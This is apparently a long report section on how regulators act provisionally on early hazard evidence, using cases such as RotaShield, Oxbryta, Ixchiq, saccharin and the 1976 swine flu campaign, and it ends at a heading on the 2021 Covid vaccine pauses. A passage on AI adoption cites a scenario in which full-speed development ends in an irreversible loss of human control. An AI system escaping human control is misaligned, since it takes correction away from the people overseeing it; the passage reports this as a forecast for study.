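By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, after doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Without the vaccine, about 51 of every 100,000 infants developed intussusception each year, so about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after 1.5 million doses. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and the reports clustered suspiciously. Twelve of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of vaccination, and 13 had just received their first dose.

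On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November while it studied whether the vaccine was responsible. The manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distributing it. By October the early results looked bad enough that Wyeth withdrew the vaccine and the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation.

In the main study, published in 2001, Trudy Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. From 3 to 14 days after a first dose, the risk was about 22 times as high as without the vaccine. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. A study of health-insurance records gave an estimate of about 1 in 11,000, and experts later agreed on roughly 1 in 10,000.

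The American decision also affected countries where rotavirus was far more dangerous. In the United States, the virus killed an estimated 20 to 40 children a year. Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that it killed about 440,000 children a year worldwide, or about 1 in 300 before the age of five.

A vaccine that prevented half of these deaths among a million children would save about 1,700 lives and cause about 100 cases of intussusception. Among a million American infants, it would also cause about 100 cases, but it would prevent fewer than ten deaths, along with many hospital stays.

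The ethicist Charles Weijer argued in 2000 that RotaShield's benefits might outweigh its risks for children in developing countries. Others replied that nobody had shown how well it worked in the poorest places, and that intussusception was more often fatal where surgeons were scarce. The calculation supports Weijer unless the vaccine worked very badly there, since even 100 deaths from intussusception would be far fewer than the rotavirus deaths it prevented. But health officials in poorer countries were reluctant to give infants a vaccine that Americans had rejected, a choice that was hard for a government to defend to parents.

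RotaShield never returned to the market. The makers of its two main successors each tested their vaccine on more than 60,000 infants, partly to look for intussusception, and the United States did not license another rotavirus vaccine until 2006. Researchers later found that the successors also cause intussusception, but less often, in roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 vaccinated American infants. Countries continue to use them because they prevent much more illness than they cause.

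### Oxbryta

Oxbryta, a tablet for sickle cell disease, is an unusual case because its suspension stayed in place even though the evidence that triggered it did not hold up. Sickle cell disease distorts red blood cells, which can block small blood vessels and cause sudden episodes of severe pain. The European Union authorised Oxbryta in February 2022.

The Commission opened an Article 20 review on 29 July 2024 because of deaths in two trials. According to the EMA (2025), the first trial was in children at higher risk of stroke, eight of whom died while taking Oxbryta and two while taking a placebo. If the groups were the same size and the drug made no difference, ten deaths would split at least this unevenly by chance about 11% of the time. In the second trial, of patients with leg ulcers, one person taking Oxbryta and nobody taking the placebo died in the first 12 weeks. Everyone then took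 Oxbryta for another 12 weeks, and eight more died.

The EMA did not recommend a suspension until 26 September, after two studies of patient registries suggested that people had more episodes of severe pain on Oxbryta than before they started it. EMA's *Suspension of sickle cell disease medicine Oxbryta* (2024) described the suspension as a precaution during the review. The Commission made the recommendation binding on 4 October.

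When the EMA's committee reached its final opinion in October 2025, the full analysis of the registries had not confirmed the increase. But patients in the two trials had suffered more pain episodes and more deaths. The main trial behind the original authorisation had found no such difference. The committee could not explain why patients in the two trials had done worse, or identify any group of patients who would benefit overall, so it recommended keeping the suspension.

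If regulators had been required to lift a restriction once its first justification failed, the drug would have returned to the market. Instead, the review considered all the evidence available by then. This approach is reasonable, although it gives a company less protection against a mistaken suspension.

Lifting the suspension might not have helped patients, because the manufacturer, Pfizer, had announced a worldwide withdrawal the day before the EMA's recommendation in 2024. Pfizer also stopped all trials of the drug and the programmes that supplied it to patients outside trials, as Bryson reported in *Pfizer withdraws Oxbryta from global markets, cites safety concerns*. The United Kingdom has since withdrawn the drug's licence, according to TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *MHRA Safety Roundup* (2026).

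### Ixchiq

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of joint pain. The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus, and in 2025 several agencies received reports that vaccinated people had fallen seriously ill with symptoms like those of chikungunya. The agencies' restrictions were similar at first but later diverged.

| | First restriction | Result of the first review | Position in late 2026 |
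|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | May 2025: not for people aged 65 or over | July 2025: age limit to go, but use only where infection is a significant risk | Licensed; in June 2026 the EMA recommended limiting it to people aged 12 and over at high risk |
| **United States** | May 2025: pause for people aged 60 or over | 6 August 2025: pause lifted with stronger warnings; 22 August: licence suspended | Licence revoked in January 2026 at the company's request |
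| **United Kingdom** | June 2025: not for people aged 65 or over | February 2026: not for people aged 60 or over, or with certain conditions | Licence withdrawn |

In the European review, the safety committee took about ten weeks to reach its recommendation. EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) reported 28 serious cases, including three deaths, mostly among people aged 65 or older or with several other illnesses. The EMA did not know how often encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, occurred after vaccination. It still recommended lifting the age limit, because chikungunya itself is also more dangerous for older people. The Commission made the decision final on 12 September.

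The FDA lifted its own pause on similar evidence. Nine days later, its staff searched VAERS again and found four more serious reports, all from abroad. Vinay Prasad, head of the FDA's vaccine centre, suspended the licence. In his memorandum, *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*, he emphasized the case of a 55-year-old man with symptoms that suggested meningitis or encephalitis. This was the seventh serious report in someone under 65, and Prasad took it as further evidence that the reaction could affect adults of any age.

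The evidence that Ixchiq could cause serious illness was already strong. Laboratories had found the vaccine strain of the virus in five patients, including in the spinal fluid of a man who died of encephalitis. None of the seven patients under 65 was known to have had this test. The extra case raised the rate of reports in this age group only from about 1 in 5,500 doses to 1 in 4,700.

Prasad also relied on a comparison of harms and benefits for travellers to an outbreak like the one on La Réunion in 2025. The table gives the FDA's estimates per 100,000 doses. The last column shows the rate of serious events reported to VAERS, calculated from the memorandum's case and dose counts.

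| Age and length of trip | Hospital stays prevented | Serious events the FDA assumed | Serious events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–64, up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| 12–64, 6 months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 or over, up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 65 or over, 6 months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

For short trips, the vaccine does more harm than good at both the reported rates and those the FDA assumed. For six-month trips, it would be worthwhile for both age groups at the reported rates, but not at the FDA's. Prasad noted that VAERS usually understates the true rate, and if it had missed about half of the cases, the vaccine would do more harm than good even for six-month trips. But the FDA's figure for younger people was 23 times the reported rate, and higher than its figure for older people, who accounted for most of the serious cases.

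His argument about the benefits was stronger. The FDA had approved Ixchiq because it produced antibodies, on condition that the company later show it prevented disease. Those studies were unfinished, yet the comparison assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective. Its real benefit might be much smaller.

The company, Valneva, responded formally to the suspension and was still waiting for further information in January 2026. It then withdrew its American applications after the FDA also put clinical research on hold over a newly reported case abroad (Valneva, 2026). The FDA's letter *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) released Valneva from all the studies it still owed, including a randomized trial that would have checked at least 10,000 vaccinated people for severe reactions.

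The United Kingdom reached the same result more slowly. In February 2026 the MHRA still judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for most people. In October its *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) announced that this was no longer true for British travellers, who could use another vaccine and avoid mosquito bites. Valneva (2026) disagreed and said the decision relied on known safety data. It sold few doses in Britain, so it did not appeal.

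The best new evidence may come from Brazil, where chikungunya is common. Valneva says a pilot programme there has vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 without finding any new safety problem. At the rate reported to VAERS for people under 65, about 13 of them would have had a serious event. "No new safety problem" could mean either 13 cases or none. Publishing the actual number would allow a much better estimate than the seven earlier reports do.

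### What made these measures provisional

A regulator can call any ban temporary, but the restrictions on these medicines differed in whether anyone had to review them, by what deadline, and using what new evidence.

Each European measure was part of a review that could end either way. The EU lifted the age limit on Ixchiq and kept the suspension of Oxbryta. When the US suspended Ixchiq, by contrast, the FDA already planned to propose withdrawing the vaccine's approval, as Prasad wrote in the same memorandum. Califano likewise suspended phenformin while the FDA was already trying to remove it. A suspension of this kind protects people during a slow legal process and is not meant to allow time for better evidence.

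The CDC's November date for RotaShield gave everyone a reason to finish the first analyses within about three months. Legal deadlines do not always work as well. Under Article 20, a final decision is meant to follow within six months of a provisional measure, but the EMA's committee gave its final opinion on Oxbryta more than a year after the interim suspension. Pfizer had already withdrawn the drug, which removed most of the urgency.

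A suspension can make a study harder to continue by cutting off the supply of new patients. The CDC avoided this problem by studying infants who had already received RotaShield. About 1.5 million doses had been given, so there were enough cases to compare. Ixchiq had reached only about 53,000 people when the FDA suspended it, and the planned American follow-up then ended with the licence. Regulators who restrict a product early may therefore have to fund research themselves, allow supervised use in a trial, or rely on countries that keep the product on sale. When governments restrict imports provisionally, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement requires them to seek the missing evidence, but this duty is of little use if nobody can collect that evidence.

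Regulators also need to be able to reverse a restriction in practice. Sweden allowed the painkiller metamizole back in 1995, 21 years after withdrawing it, and withdrew it again in 1999. But a company has to be willing to resume sales. Wyeth, Pfizer and Valneva each withdrew a product or its licence while a temporary measure was in force or under discussion, and no agency could make them resume sales.

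## How often early hazard findings proved right

Whether a regulator should act on a hazard, wait for a measured risk or restrict a product provisionally depends partly on how often early findings turn out to be right. Waiting mainly prolongs the harm if nearly all of them are right, but acting at once mainly takes harmless products off the market if most are wrong. Researchers have tried to find out how often early findings are right by reviewing past alarms and by comparing the results of animal tests with effects in people.

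### The 88 alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of case studies in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in four works on the subject.

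They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. First, the authorities must have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Ordering more research or putting a chemical on a list of concern did not count. Second, later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. To judge the science, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on reviews by national agencies, and otherwise on journal articles.

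*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, updated the study and listed every case.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or the environment are exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
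| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but no authority acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one danger and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The authorities acted, and the suspected risk was not there | 4 | Saccharin |

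Acid rain is in the first category because a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism but can form carcinogens called nitrosamines. American officials cut the amount of nitrite rather than banning it, and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

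Two of the four false positives were responses to natural threats that did not materialize as feared. One was the 1976 swine flu campaign. The other was the US Department of Agriculture's 1971 decision to have more corn planted in case southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, again destroyed much of the harvest.

The other two false positives began with animal studies. In 1968 the United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The WHO concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat, and the FDA soon began to allow more uses of irradiation.

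Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats. The FDA proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that appears irrelevant to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known about this process in 1977, so the warning was a reasonable decision that turned out to be mistaken.

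### What four out of 88 can show

Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Their study does show that critics' favourite examples of false positives are often poor ones, but it does not give an error rate for regulation. Its 88 cases are all ones that critics called false positives, so they exclude restrictions that nobody disputes and needless restrictions on obscure chemicals that no critic wrote about.

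The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unresolved cases, which make up 32 of the 64 cases classed as real risks, false positives or "the jury is still out". It would be 6% (4 of 64) if all 32 turned out to be real risks, and 56% (36 of 64) if all turned out to be harmless.

Later evidence has strengthened some of these findings and weakened others. The alarm over Teflon involved PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers used to make it. *PFAS Toxicity*, a 2026 review of claims about the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, reports that IARC now places PFOA in Group 1, although the evidence of cancer in people is still limited. That classification does not show that non-stick pans harm anyone. A 2024 review commissioned by the WHO found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

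Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, challenged the 28 "real" risks as well. He thought it was an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle against past cases, but objected that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, its reasons for doing so included:

- that a company had contaminated its own product;
- that nobody knew of a safe threshold;
- that regulators had assumed a high exposure, such as children swallowing contaminated soil;
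- that an epidemiological study had found an association, even an ambiguous one.

Criteria like these, he wrote, could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

Some entries on the list support him, such as benzene in Perrier mineral water. Benzene certainly causes leukaemia, but the bottles contained only traces. Another is monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the FDA regards as generally safe.

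Hansen and colleagues published a response the same year. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accepted that judging such evidence is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They said their method was transparent enough for others to repeat, and they remained confident, given the large number of cases, that real false positives were rare.

This does not fully answer Cox, because the study used different standards for the two outcomes. A false positive required high confidence that the risk was absent, whereas a real risk required only a hazard and some exposure, with no minimum size. If a government spent heavily to remove a tiny risk, that would not count as a false positive, although critics of precaution object to such spending. But Cox offered only a possible explanation for the low count and did not show that most of the 28 risks were imaginary.

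Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives are rare because regulators are slow to act. Agencies face court challenges and cost-benefit requirements, and affected companies may accuse them of creating hysteria. If so, the count is low because regulators usually wait for strong evidence. Acting on weaker evidence would probably produce more false positives.

A smaller study started from warnings instead of alleged mistakes. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, using a list another researcher compiled in the 1970s. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42%. Many of the warnings never led to regulation.

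Mazur's figures depend on judgement too. Hansen and Tickner rated monosodium glutamate and mercury in fish, both alleged false alarms taken from his book, as real risks. Mazur found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from officials or campaigners, which may be his most useful finding for a regulator. The amount of news coverage made no difference to how often warnings were right.

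### What a positive animal test is worth

Many early warnings about cancer come from animal tests, and scientists disagree about how far to trust them. Huff, Jacobson and Davis defend the tests in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* (2008). They note that every known human carcinogen that researchers have tested adequately also causes cancer in animals, and that nearly a third of human carcinogens were discovered in animals first, including vinyl chloride, formaldehyde, 1,3-butadiene and ethylene oxide. Governments did not regulate most of these until human evidence had accumulated.

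The figure of one third may understate what animal tests can do, because many carcinogens were known before such tests became routine. *Listing Occupational Carcinogens* (2004) checked its list of definite workplace carcinogens against older reviews and found that experts had recognized half of them by 1964. The testing guidelines that Huff and colleagues discuss date from the 1960s and early 1970s, so animal studies had little chance to identify those substances first.

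Huff and colleagues also claim that the cancers almost always appear in the same organs in people and animals. Pearce and colleagues, who also defend animal tests, are more cautious, saying that animal and human results often agree on whether an agent causes cancer but may differ on which organ is affected.

The critics' main reply concerns the direction of the inference. Huff and colleagues start with known human carcinogens and look back at the animal results. A regulator starts with a positive animal result and needs to know whether the substance will harm people. Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

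- **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful substances that test positive.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless substances that test negative.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of positive results that are right.

High sensitivity does not guarantee a high predictive value. A test that came out positive for every substance would detect all human carcinogens but would not distinguish them from other substances.

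Suppose laboratories test 1,000 substances, of which 100 (10%) cause cancer in people. With a sensitivity of 90%, the tests flag 90 of the 100. If the specificity is 50%, they also flag 450 of the 900 harmless substances, so 90 of the 540 positive results are right, or about 17%. If the specificity is 90%, they flag 90 harmless substances, and half of the 180 positive results are right.

If *p* is the share of tested substances that are harmful, *s* the test's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). The table shows how much this value also depends on which substances laboratories choose to test.

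| Harmful share of tested substances | Positives that are right, at 50% specificity | Positives that are right, at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 64% | 90% |

With a harmful share of 10% and a specificity of 50%, raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the predictive value only from 17% to 18%. Even if Huff and colleagues are right that animal tests detect every human carcinogen, we would still know very little about how many positive results are false.

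Repeating the test in a second species can help much more. If the two tests make independent errors and a regulator counts only substances positive in both, the predictive value in the first row rises from 17% to 26%, or from 50% to 90%. The gain would be smaller if the same process, irrelevant to humans, caused tumours in both species. Under this rule, a regulator would not have counted saccharin as a carcinogen, because it caused bladder cancer only in rats.

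Nobody knows the specificity of animal tests. To measure it, researchers would need a large set of substances known to be harmless to people, and it is very hard to prove that a substance never causes cancer. Lois Gold and Bruce Ames, who compiled a large database of animal cancer tests, reported that more than half of the chemicals tested in both rats and mice caused tumours in at least one of the two species. If half of tested substances test positive and the sensitivity is 90%, the predictive value is 1.8 times the share of tested substances that are harmful to people. It would be 18% if a tenth of them were harmful and 90% if half were.

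Estimates of how often early hazard findings proved right depend on what counts as harmful. A National Academies discussion of regulatory errors warns that real decisions usually concern how dangerous a substance is, not just whether it is a carcinogen. A potent rat carcinogen might also cause cancer in people at high doses, but never at the doses they encounter. IARC would be right to call it a hazard, although restricting it would prevent no cancers. Supporters of regulating on an identified hazard can therefore report a better record for early findings than critics do from the same tests.

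Shanks and colleagues think a medical test should have a predictive value of at least 95%. Two of the three worked for Americans For Medical Advancement, a group that opposes using animals to predict human responses. Jacobson belonged to the consumer group that later petitioned the FDA about Red No. 3. The 95% standard seems too strict for a regulator, because many people would avoid a food dye with a 50% chance of being a carcinogen, especially if other dyes were available.

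*Cell proliferation and carcinogenesis*, a 2024 paper on screening methods, also says that long-term rodent tests frequently fail to predict effects in people. It raises the familiar objections about species differences and high test doses. Evidence on how a substance acts in the body can help settle both objections, as it eventually did for saccharin.

Regulators can also reduce false alarms by demanding more from each study, but they will miss more carcinogens. Some agencies discounted tumours in the glyphosate studies because they did not become steadily more common with every increase in dose. According to Chartres and colleagues, this requirement greatly increases the chance of missing a real effect. Suppose stricter rules raised the specificity in the first example from 50% to 90% but cut the sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The predictive value would rise from 17% to 40%, and the number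 of missed carcinogens from 10 to 40.

Huff and colleagues propose changing the tests in the opposite direction, by exposing animals from before birth and watching them for at least 30 months. Most rodent studies end after two years, when a rat is roughly as old as a person of 60 to 65, although about 80% of human cancers occur after 60. These changes might reveal carcinogens that the usual tests miss. But old rats develop more tumours even without exposure, which can make the substance's effect harder to detect.

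### Agents that IARC moved up or down

IARC has been classifying agents long enough for some of its early suspicions to prove right or wrong. The table lists seven of the agents it later moved to another group.

| Agent | Earlier group | Latest group | Main reason for the latest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive gasoline | 2B | 1 | Human studies found bladder cancer and leukaemia |
| Phenacetin, a painkiller | 2A | 1 | Other data supported the human evidence on painkillers containing it |
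| Acrylonitrile, used to make plastics | 2A, then 2B | 1 | Human studies found lung cancer |
| Dieldrin, an insecticide | 3 | 2A | Human studies suggested a link with breast cancer, and animal evidence was sufficient |
| Amitrole, a weedkiller | 2B | 3 | The process behind the animal tumours was not thought relevant to people |
| Saccharin | 2B | 3 | The process behind the rat tumours did not appear to operate in people |
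| Coffee | 2B | 3 | Better human studies did not support a link with bladder cancer |

Notes in IARC (2019) record that "other relevant data", beyond the human and animal cancer studies, helped to lower amitrole's classification and raise phenacetin's. Mechanistic evidence can therefore weaken or strengthen an animal finding. Amitrole causes thyroid tumours in rodents by disturbing their hormones, much as the dye Red No. 3 is thought to do. Under its rules, IARC put amitrole in Group 3 because of this evidence, but the Delaney Clause did not let the FDA consider such evidence for the dye.

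Reclassification can take decades. IARC first placed gasoline in Group 2B in 1989, and Certifico's *List of Classifications by cancer site* (2026) dates the evaluation that put it in Group 1 to 2025. An interim downgrade can also mislead. By 2000 IARC had lowered acrylonitrile from "probably" to "possibly" carcinogenic. A reader at the time might have concluded that the first alarm was exaggerated, but IARC placed acrylonitrile in Group 1 in 2024.

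These examples show that early suspicions can prove right or wrong, but counting the examples cannot show how often each happens. IARC reviews only agents already under suspicion and, according to Cogliano and colleagues, re-evaluates them when significant new data appear. An agent that nobody studies again keeps its old classification.

In a more systematic comparison, *Listing Occupational Carcinogens* found that nearly 90% of the substances classified as definite workplace carcinogens in 2004 had already been classified as definite or probable in 1987. But this comparison also starts from confirmed carcinogens, so it doesn't show how often suspicions proved right. To find that out, researchers would have to follow every substance suspected in 1987, including those that nobody studied again.

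### Why the record stays incomplete

A ban can remove the evidence needed to judge it. If a government bans a food additive after a rat study, people stop eating it, and no later study can compare current users with non-users. The additive would cause no cancers in the years after the ban, whether the ban had prevented 1,000 cases or none.

Shanks and colleagues argue that defenders of animal testing often credit it with protecting people from abandoned drugs and chemicals without proving that these products would have harmed anyone. Companies dropped the products after bad animal results, so nobody took them, and critics cannot prove that they were harmless either.

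A lack of human evidence does not show that an animal result was wrong. Even when a product stays in use, epidemiologists may be unable to detect its harm, and often nobody is collecting the data. Huff and colleagues note in *Longer Rodent Bioassay* (2008), a reply to critics, that the last national survey of workplace carcinogens in the United States took place in the twentieth century.

Money also affects which suspicions scientists resolve. Saccharin was a popular product with no close substitute at the time, so companies had good reason to pay for research that might clear it. Hansen and Tickner describe it as one of the most thoroughly tested hazards ever. The maker of a minor industrial solvent would probably switch to another chemical instead of funding years of research. Restrictions on such products, whether mistaken or correct, are therefore unlikely to appear in any list of false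 positives or successes.

Researchers can recover some of this evidence after a ban by studying people who were exposed before it, as the CDC did with RotaShield, or by testing blood samples that hospitals have stored. For a cancer that takes 20 years to develop, someone would have to record who was exposed before the ban and keep paying for the study long afterwards.

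## What acting early and acting late each cost

Whether a regulator should act on an early warning depends on how often such warnings are right, how much harm the product would do if this one is right, and how much harm a restriction would do if the warning is wrong. The harm from a restriction may be small, as when a confectioner switches to another dye, or large, as when patients lose a vaccine that could save their lives.

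### A rule for an unknown rate

A simple rule combines these considerations. Restrict the product if

*p* × *r* × *N* × *h* × *e* > *C*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the hazard is real;
- *r* is how often the harm occurs per use, if the hazard is real;
- *N* is the number of uses before better data arrive;
- *h* is the harm done by each event, in the same units as *C*;
- *e* is the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent;
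- *C* is the cost of the restriction, including the benefits that users lose.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new drug causes liver failure, and that if it does, it will harm 1 patient in 10,000. A million patients will take the drug before a good study is finished. The expected number of cases is 0.3 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 30. This averages two possibilities, a 70% chance of no cases and a 30% chance of about 100. If each case does €1 million of harm and restricting the drug would prevent 80% of them, the restriction is worth up to €24 million.

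Now suppose nobody knows the rate, and plausible guesses run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to restrictions that cost €1 million, €10 million and €500 million.

| Rate if the hazard is real | Expected cases | Harm prevented | Cost €1 million | Cost €10 million | Cost €500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | €2.4 million | Restrict | Do not restrict | Do not restrict |
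| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | €24 million | Restrict | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | €240 million | Restrict | Restrict | Do not restrict |

The unknown rate changes the decision only when the restriction costs €10 million. In that case the break-even rate, *C* / (*p* × *N* × *h* × *e*), is about 1 in 24,000. The regulator only needs to know whether the true rate is above or below this figure, and a rough study may be enough to find out.

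A regulator who has to decide before such a study is done can average the possible rates, weighting each by its probability. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, their average is about 1 in 2,700, and the restriction is worth about €89 million, nearly four times its value at the middle rate. The highest rate accounts for most of the average, so not knowing the rate can strengthen the case for acting. But anyone can then justify a restriction by imagining a high enough rate, so the weights should come from evidence.

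Slow research increases *N*. The median time between the first report of a reaction and a drug's withdrawal is six years, during which many people can take the drug. But a longer restriction also causes a greater loss, because users go without the product for longer. If the harm from the product and the loss from restricting it both grow steadily, the length of the wait does not affect which is larger. One-off losses, such as a company closing its only factory, do affect which is larger.

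### Option value

The rule treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often act now and change course later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value that flexibility. Its value is now called quasi-option value, or simply option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

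Suppose clearing a forest for crops would bring in 100. Left standing, the forest is worth 160 if it contains valuable medicinal plants and 20 if it doesn't. Both are equally likely, so its average value is 90, and the owner should clear it. But suppose a survey will show within a year whether the plants are there. An owner who waits can keep the forest if they are, for 160, and clear it if they aren't, for 100. The average is 130, which is 30 more than clearing at once, so waiting is better if the year's lost crops are worth less than 30.

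This reasoning supports an early restriction when a product might do permanent harm and researchers can study it while it is off the market. Consumers who stop eating a carcinogenic additive cannot undo their past exposure. A restriction leaves regulators free to permit or ban the product once toxicologists finish their work.

Option value can also count against a restriction, because the restriction's effects may be irreversible too. A company may abandon a suspended product and end its trials. Sometimes a harm can be discovered only through use. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that the case for some development is stronger if developers can learn the consequences of an irreversible project only by starting it. Their example is oil exploration, where a company has to drill to find out what is there. They think environmental harms are usually different, because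 biologists can study a forest without clearing it. They also point out that a little development may provide most of the information, making full development unnecessary.

Economists who write about AI also disagree about how society learns of the dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about them over time, however widely the technology is used. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, because some industries might be unable to give the technology up after a disaster. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers harms only through use, which generally favours faster adoption.

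Whether a technology is worth launching can depend on whether society can later drop it, as a small example based on Gans's model shows. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year and has a 50% chance of also doing damage of 25 a year. The expected loss in the first year is 2.5. If that year's use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can drop it if so, the second year has an expected gain of 5, and the launch is worthwhile overall. If society cannot drop it, the second year brings another expected loss of 2.5.

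*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial. If it chooses a trial, it uses the results to decide on public release or withdrawal. This works only if the trial is large enough to reveal the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They favour having the regulator cap how fast a technology can expand and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence that a pause would have been a mistake, because a precaution against a danger with a 10% chance will look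 unnecessary nine times out of ten, even if it was worth taking.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much users might lose if AI development slowed. Its scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and starts from a 75% chance that full-speed development ends in an irreversible loss of human control. If a company did safety research first and then resumed development, the chance would fall to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If safety research were more productive, the loss could be about 4%. These figures rest on untested assumptions, but they show that the loss from a delay depends partly on how much researchers can learn during it.

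### The 1976 swine flu campaign

One of the four false positives in the study of 88 alleged false alarms shows the harm an unnecessary precaution can do. In early 1976 a new strain of flu appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. More than 200 recruits had caught it, apparently from one another. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

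Officials had to decide within weeks. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point in the year, after which restarting production would have taken several months (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign of about $137 million to vaccinate the whole population.

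The sum was small compared with the damage a pandemic could do. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar economic loss, the campaign was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination began in the autumn and reached 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, and the government halted the campaign.

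*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* counted 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had recently received the vaccine. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. According to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, a CDC summary, later flu vaccines have caused at most one or two extra cases per million doses in the seasons when researchers found any increase.

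The federal health department spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost the government about $100 million in all, including $83 million in compensation. With these costs included, the break-even chance of a pandemic rises to about 11%. An official could still defend the campaign if they put the chance at 20%, but not at 2%.

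One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The government would still have paid for production, but it would have avoided nearly all the injuries and lawsuits. Hansen and Tickner say the committee never really discussed the idea. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, and a few members reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long.

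Sencer had some reason to worry, because in 1957 officials had used only about a quarter of the vaccine before massive outbreaks began. At the pace the 1976 campaign achieved, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken about 44 weeks. But a stockpile could have protected the most vulnerable people first. Sencer and Millar still maintain that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, although they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. Sencer was not a neutral judge, because he had recommended the campaign and lost his job over it.

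### The Covid-19 vaccine pauses of 2021

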